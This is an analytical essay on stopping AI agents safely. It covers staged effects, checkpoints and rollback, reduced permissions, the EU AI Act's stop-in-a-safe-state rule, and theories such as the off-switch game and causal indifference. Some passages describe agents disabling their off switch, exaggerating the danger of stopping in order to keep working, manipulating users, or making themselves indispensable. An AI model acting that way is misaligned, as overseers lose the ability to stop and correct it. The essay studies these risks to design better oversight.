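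A developer can store the last column of the table with the task, so that the right response to a stop is recorded for each step. The person or program that triggers the stop then does not have to know how far the agent has got. This lets the task meet the first condition, that the safe state is known in advance, even though the safe state changes along the way.

Some tasks have no safe order. A new provider might refuse to open an account until the old one is closed. When a task has two irreversible steps, such as paying for a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable hotel, stopping between them is unsafe whichever comes first.

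### Holding effects back until the work passes its checks

With staging, the agent prepares its requests to outside systems but does not send them. They wait in a queue until the whole task has passed its checks, and then another program sends them. If somebody stops the agent before that point, the program deletes the queue and none of the requests are sent.

Suppose the agent works for 20 minutes, sends its first outside request after 5 minutes and its last after 17. A stop at a random moment has a 60% chance of falling between those two requests. If a program instead holds the requests and releases them all within six seconds at the end, the chance is 0.5%. Staging the requests this way shortens the dangerous interval but cannot remove it, because the payment service, the old provider and the new one still act separately.

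Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind in *Cordon*. Changes to files go into a copy that only the agent sees, and messages and other outside requests go into an "effect outbox". Cordon also tracks which earlier results each result came from. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable by itself, but the system can trace the message back to the key and hold the message.

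Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that they had designed to go wrong. An unprotected agent let the harmful effect through in all 45. Simpler protections, modelled on existing products and research, stopped it in 14 and detected it too late in another five. Cordon stopped it in all 45. Cordon also did not reduce the agent's performance on two standard benchmarks of ordinary work. The agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one, and 100% with or without it on the other.

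Another test measured what remained after undoing a bad step. Cordon's rollback took about 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. Restoring files with Git, the usual version-control program, typically left 73 differences behind, and the task could not continue in any trial. A more thorough clean-up with Git worked in 12 of the 15 trials. The trials covered only local files, because Cordon cannot take back a message it has released.

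A crash during the release is the remaining weak point. Cordon is designed to mark each request as pending or sent, and to resend one only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves the request for people to sort out. The rollback trials undid bad steps but did not test a crash during the release.

Staging also takes time. When a person approved every risky action, the 45 tasks took an average of 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. The paper's headline savings of 25% to 28% exclude the wait for approval and come largely from Cordon cutting unsafe runs short.

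A queued request can also go out of date. The $90 offer may expire while the request waits for approval. Ding and colleagues describe a design that rechecks the conditions behind the approval just before a delayed action, and blocks the action if they have changed. Staging cannot help an agent that needs a reply before it can choose its next step, like the one negotiating for a customer.

### Saving a copy to return to

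A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's working files and running programs. Checkpoints are the easiest method to add because they do not require anyone to understand the task, but restoring one does not by itself undo outside effects, such as a charged card or a closed account.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines checkpoints with compensating actions. The system makes a local copy only between tool calls, once any request in progress has finished. Before the agent changes rows in an outside database, the system saves the old values, and afterwards it notes which rows are new. It does all this within one database transaction, so a crash cannot separate the change from the record needed to undo it. On a rollback, it first reverses the outside changes, starting with the latest, and then restores the local copy.

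If Planarian cannot make a request reversible, it rejects the request before acting on it. The prototype can reverse changes only in SQL databases, so it would refuse to charge the customer's card until someone wrote a rule for refunds. RAC instead assumes that a tool with no known compensation has no lasting effects. Perera and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of a print command, which has no "unprint" but should not cause an error. The same assumption would let an agent close an account that nobody can reopen.

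Refusing is the better default for an agent that handles accounts or money, because wrongly closing an account may leave somebody without a phone, which is worse than the brief delay caused by blocking a print command. Developers could avoid most needless refusals by listing the tools that only read information.

By replaying recorded runs, Guo and colleagues found that saving a copy after every step added about 1% to the running time of nine system-administration tasks. It added 3% on 50 database tasks, including the rollback at the end. They did not report how often a rollback left everything in the right state. Their largest reported improvement was in a Mario game, where an agent's score rose fifteenfold when it could return to earlier positions and try again.

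The agent also has to be told that its surroundings have changed. Planarian keeps the conversation and adds a note about what it restored and how earlier attempts ended. *AgentRewind* (2026) rolls back the conversation along with the surroundings but keeps a separate memory of previous attempts. Both methods are meant to keep the agent from repeating the mistake that caused the rollback.

Sun and colleagues tested a stricter separation in a data analysis agent. The agent works in short units of exploring the data, running code and checking the result. If a check fails, the system discards the attempt and tries again, up to twice, and later units see only results that passed. The agent scored 74.6% on 104 tasks, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same language model, though with another model the lead was only about three points. In one group of tasks, keeping failed attempts in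 the workspace and memory lowered the score from 90.0% to 78.3%. Clearing away failed work therefore helps even when nobody interrupts the agent. The design also includes ways to compensate for effects outside the system, but the experiments did not test them.

The latest copy is often the wrong one to restore. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined on question-answering tasks, the first error typically occurred 18% of the way through and typically took another 67% of the run to become visible. In a 100-step task, that would put the error near step 18 and the first visible sign near step 85. A copy saved at step 84 would already contain the error. The system therefore needs to keep older copies, and somebody has to work out which ones predate the error.

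Repeating the work after a rollback brings back the problem of duplicate requests. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model writes each request afresh, so a repeated payment request may differ slightly from the original. If the program calculates the reference number from the request's wording, the payment service will treat the repeat as a new request. The program should therefore assign the number to the step and save it before the first attempt.

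### When others have already acted

A saga's steps take effect one at a time, so other people and programs can see the intermediate states and rely on them. Suppose a second agent has given the customer's bank the number from the new phone account. If the first agent then backs out and closes the account, the bank will send login codes to a disconnected number. SagaLLM's record of dependencies is meant to catch such cases, but it covers only actions that somebody has entered in it, and it doesn't include the bank's own records.

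Agents that work in parallel can also erase each other's changes, as happened to the second writer in Waghmare and Sufi's test. Suppose a shop has ten phones in stock. Agent A reserves one, reducing the count to nine, and agent B reserves another, reducing it to eight. If agent A cancels by restoring the old value, the count goes back to ten and the shop may sell a phone that B has reserved. If A's compensating action adds one instead, the count is nine, which is correct.

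Planarian restores old values, so it assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime. It also handles outside requests one at a time. When an agent splits into parallel attempts, a new branch is not allowed to change an outside service that can reverse changes only through compensating actions, because undoing one branch could disturb another. This rule keeps the records consistent, but it limits the branches to experimenting on local files.

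### Carrying on with fewer powers

An agent does not always have to stop completely. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes six responses besides allowing or blocking an action: pausing, passing the decision to a person, removing some of the agent's permissions, changing the details of the action, postponing it, and rolling back. The rules can depend on what the agent has already done. For instance, an agent that has read confidential files could lose permission to send anything outside the company but keep working inside it.

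Tallam's design also limits the permissions one agent can pass to another. If a person delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to a second agent, the second agent holds only permissions that everyone before it in the chain also held. In Tallam's tests, the core decision program took a few microseconds per decision and applied the limits correctly in every trial. The full system has not yet been tested on working agents.

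Removing an agent's permissions resembles the way Airbus flight controls give up functions in steps, and it can go wrong in a similar way if the remaining functions don't suit the situation. Suppose the phone agent is following the original order of steps, and a monitor flags it as suspicious just after it has closed the old account. If the monitor then removes its permission to open accounts, the customer is left without a phone. The remaining permissions have to let the agent either finish the move or reverse it.

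The same applies to a full stop. An operator who cancels all the agent's passwords may also disable the program that was going to issue the refund. The recovery program therefore needs its own access, limited to the compensating actions on file, and should be able to use that access without the agent's cooperation. This matters most when the operator stopped the agent because it no longer seemed trustworthy.

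Another option is to pass the work to a weaker model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a less capable model. For a single question, the user may just get a worse answer. In the middle of a task, the weaker model takes over whatever the first one left half done, and it has to work out the state of the accounts before it can do anything useful. In the tests by Trofimov and Novikov, older models made harmful repairs about twice as often as newer ones, so the middle of a task may be a poor time to switch.

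Handing the task to the weaker model is safer at a prepared stopping point, such as the row in which both phone accounts work. If the switch cannot wait, an ordinary program can first follow the stored instructions for the current step to bring the task to such a point. The weaker model then starts from a state that somebody has already judged safe to leave.

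## Do laws and theories of AI shutdown assume that off is harmless?

The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*, paragraph 4(e)).

A plain off switch would not satisfy this wording if cutting the power left the system in a dangerous condition, so the wording does not treat every halt as harmless. But it assumes that a safe state exists and that the system can reach it whenever somebody presses the button.

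The Act's high-risk uses include sorting job applications and ranking emergency calls by urgency. If the sorting software halts, recruiters can read the applications the next day. But if the call-ranking software halts, callers are safe only if human dispatchers can take over at once. The safe state then includes having enough trained dispatchers on shift, which the software's maker cannot build into the product.

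### Who must provide the safe state, and from when?

The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The requirement applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider might argue that software that only gives advice needs no stop button. An agent that moves phone accounts would probably fall outside the article, because moving phone accounts is not a listed high-risk use.

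The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI embedded in regulated products.

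The Act does not define "safe state", and neither does any published European standard under it. Missing standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on how a provider organises its work to manage quality, and the rest were still in development. Even a finished standard may let the designer choose the safe state, as IEC 61508 does.

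### California's shutdown clause

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to promptly shut down every copy they controlled. When doing so, they would have had to consider, "as appropriate", whether the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

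The bill recognised that stopping can do harm, but did not require anyone to prepare a safe way to stop. The EU requires stopping to have a safe result, but does not mention that it can do harm. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require a shutdown capability.

Shutting down a whole model interrupts all its users' tasks at once. At the rates in the staging example, about 6,000 of 10,000 agents would stop after sending only some of their outside requests, compared with about 50 if every agent held its requests until the end.

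### The off-switch game

Theorists have mostly asked whether an AI system would let people switch it off, and have simplified what happens afterwards. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has three choices:

- It can act at once, which has a value U for the human. The human knows U, but the robot does not.
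- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it or switches the robot off.
- It can switch itself off.

Being switched off has a value of zero. If the human always allows the action when it would help and prevents it when it would harm, the robot gains from leaving the switch alone, and waiting is never worse for it than the other two options.

Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance that its action is worth 10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 9, because the human blocks the action if it would be harmful, and the robot then gets zero instead of −50.

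If switching off does harm worth c, the human still blocks the harmful action as long as c is below 50, so waiting is worth 9 − 0.1c. The last column of the table shows how often the human could mistakenly stop a helpful action before the robot would do better by acting without permission.

| Harm from switching off | Acting at once | Waiting, if the human makes no mistakes | Mistaken stops the robot can tolerate |
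|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 | 56% of helpful actions |
| 20 | 4 | 7 | 11% of helpful actions |
| 50 | 4 | 4 | None |

Giving switching off a negative value does not by itself invalidate the theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value to zero "without loss of generality", and a human who knows the true value of stopping can compare the action with that instead. But mistakes do much more harm when the value is negative, because a mistaken press of the button is then a false trip without a safe state.

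The human may also not know how much harm switching off does. If the harm is 60, a well-informed human lets even the harmful action proceed, because stopping would be worse. A human who assumes that off is harmless presses the button anyway, and waiting is then worth only 3. A robot that cares about the human's interests therefore has a reason to disable the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss poor human judgement. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. The problem in their model is the toddler's judgement, because switching off still has a value of zero. On a real road, stopping in a traffic lane would also be dangerous.

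Later versions of the off-switch game change their assumptions about the players more than their assumptions about shutdown. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) keeps the value of shutdown at zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) changes how the game models people who choose badly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. The value of stopping the phone agent, however, depends on how much of its task it has completed.

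In the original game, the human also decides before the action begins. Switching off is then like cancelling surgery before the first incision, so giving it a value close to zero is reasonable.

### What safe interruptibility guarantees

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* considers what happens when people repeatedly interrupt a robot while it is learning. In its example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts down the robot if it is outside and carries it indoors. These interruptions reduce the average reward for working outside to at most 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, though nobody wanted that.

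"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as part of the task. A safely interruptible robot eventually learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. Q-learning, a common learning method, already has this property because it rates each action by assuming the best next action will follow. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the next action the robot actually takes, so interruptions distort its ratings unless programmers modify the method.

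The guarantee of safe interruptibility covers what the robot learns, not whether the interruption is safe. Designers choose what the robot does when interrupted, such as stepping back from a cliff or freezing. The definition allows any choice, so a robot that freezes in front of a lorry could still be safely interruptible. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible actions.

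A robot that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to prepare for interruption. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge this problem for planned interruptions, such as one at 2 a.m. every night. They would like the robot to arrange its current tasks so that the interruption does little damage, but say this may need "a completely different solution".

### When doing nothing is the standard of safety

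Research on side effects builds the same assumption into the way it measures harm. A robot told to cross a room quickly may break a vase because nobody mentioned vases. To discourage this, designers subtract a penalty from its reward:

reward = task reward − β × (distance from a baseline)

The baseline is a state of the world that the designers compare against, and β sets how heavily deviations from it count. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains why the starting state is a poor baseline. In the paper's simulated sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. A robot that has to keep everything as it was will take the dish away before the customer can eat it.

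Researchers therefore often use an inaction baseline, the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. A stepwise version asks what would have happened if the robot had skipped only its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as having the same effect as being turned off for that step, so damage is measured against what would have happened with the robot off.

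*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving on a highway. If the agent does nothing, the car probably crashes. A penalty for any departure from that inaction baseline would discourage the steering that prevents the crash. Starting the comparison earlier does not help if the agent took over a car that was already moving. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) also warns that the stepwise baseline may favour inaction when safety requires action.

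A penalty that counts only lost possibilities does not penalize the steering itself, but it is still too lenient if the baseline is bad. Suppose a car can reach 100 future states if it is undamaged, 60 of those if it is badly scraped, and 10 of those 60 if it has crashed. Scraping the barrier loses 40 states when the baseline is a car parked safely on the shoulder, but none when the baseline is the crash, which makes the penalty zero.

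Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe policy to use as the baseline, but warn that this is slow and not always feasible. Safety filters depend on much the same expert knowledge.

### Making harmless shutdown a requirement

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, do not assume that off is harmless. They make it one of three conditions that an agent has to meet:

- Obedience means that the agent shuts down whenever the human asks, along with any other agents it has created.
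- Vigilance means that the human asks for a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. The agent must not prevent this by deceiving or threatening the human.
- Caution means that shutting the agent down would leave the human, on average, no worse off than a neutral level of zero.

An agent that meets all three does no harm on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks the agent to stop and it obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, which is no worse than zero.

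Without caution, an obedient agent could make itself indispensable, for example by taking over a company's accounts so completely that nobody else could pay the staff. A sensible manager would then never press the shutdown button, however badly the agent behaved in other ways.

Caution is an average, so an agent can pass the test even if stopping is disastrous in rare cases. If stopping is worth +1 in 99% of cases and −90 in the other 1%, the average is +0.09 and the agent passes. Carey and Everitt allow for a separate shutdown problem at each moment, which would reveal a step in a task where stopping is usually dangerous, but the average would still obscure rare circumstances that make stopping dangerous at a given step.

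A designer also cannot check caution without knowing what people value. Carey and Everitt point out that a designer who knew this completely could build an agent that simply did what people wanted, and instructions would hardly be necessary. They suggest rewarding small or reversible effects as an approximation, although that brings back the problem of choosing a baseline. They also note that switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous. Ideally, they write, an agent that is shut down would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user.

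### Plans with an abort button

Arbital, a website that collected explanations of AI alignment, distinguishes shutting an agent down from aborting its plan. *Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes an AI system that has to paint a car pink and builds tiny self-copying machines to do it. Shutting down the system might not affect the machines, which could go on copying themselves. If the plan is abortable, the system has designed the machines from the start so that one command makes them all destroy themselves. The unfinished work and the abort together then leave the world almost unchanged.

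An abort therefore needs some action after the stop, which the agent has to prepare before it starts. In *Shutdown problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) treats aborting as optional, describing the goal as suspending safely to disk "and possibly" aborting plans in progress. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* adds that a goal for shutdown must identify harmless behaviour, because if the agent merely became indifferent to every outcome, its internal processes might carry on through inertia.

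Minimizing change is not always the right aim either. The Arbital page *low impact* gives the example of an AI system told to shut down a nuclear plant. People would want it to make every effort to prevent a release of radioactivity, not to cause the usual amount of disturbance.

### Who decides whether it is safe to stop?

An agent that is allowed to refuse to stop when stopping would be dangerous has an excuse to refuse at other times. It might overestimate the danger by mistake, or exaggerate it in order to finish its task. In the example above, when the human assumes that off is harmless, a robot that estimates the harm at 60 instead of 20 acts without permission instead of waiting. An agent could also begin one delicate step after another, so that there was never a good time to stop.

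Carey and Everitt show that people can lose the ability to correct an agent that relies on its own judgement. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and disobeys instructions, but works out what the user really wants and shuts down whenever it should. The user benefits as long as the chatbot is right. If the user comes to care most about being obeyed, the same behaviour does harm and the user cannot correct it.

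An agent that always stops immediately avoids this problem but may leave a car in a traffic lane or a customer without a phone. The proposed solution is for the agent to prepare for an interruption in advance, while the human still decides whether to stop it. The clearest mathematical form of this is causal indifference, an idea that Carey and Everitt take from Jessica Taylor. The agent plans both for receiving the stop command and for not receiving it, but ignores its own power to influence which happens.

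The phone account example shows how this method differs from an older one, utility indifference. Utility indifference compensates the agent for being stopped, so the agent plans as if the stop command will not come. Suppose opening the new account first loses the agent 1 point because the customer briefly pays for two accounts.

| Order of steps | Score if nobody intervenes | Score if somebody stops the agent midway | Sum |
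|---|---|---|---|
| Close the old account first | 100 | −200 | −100 |
| Open the new account first | 99 | −5 | 94 |

An agent with utility indifference compares only 100 with 99 and closes the old account first, while an agent with causal indifference compares the sums and opens the new account first. The causally indifferent agent gains nothing by preventing or provoking the stop, but it gains by preparing for it.

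Carey and Everitt's formula penalises only a failure to shut down, so a designer would have to add a penalty for the harm that shutdown leaves behind, as this example does. Equal weights can also make the agent prepare too much. If people stop one task in 10,000 midway, the safer order loses 1 point each time and prevents an average loss of only about 0.02 points. Causal indifference also gives the agent no reason to inform people properly, so they may press the button without knowing what it will interrupt.

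The human could have two commands, like stop categories 0 and 1 for machines. One would cut the agent off immediately. The other would start a short, prepared wind-down with a fixed time limit, using the methods for building stopping points into a task. The agent could warn the human what either command would leave unfinished, but could not veto the command or extend the time limit. If people no longer trust the agent, the separate recovery program should carry out the wind-down.

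Article 14 divides the work similarly. The provider has to prepare the safe state, and the overseer decides when to use it. When nobody can prepare one, as with two non-refundable bookings that are each useless without the other, the human has to decide earlier. The agent can ask for approval before making the first booking, when a refusal still costs almost nothing.
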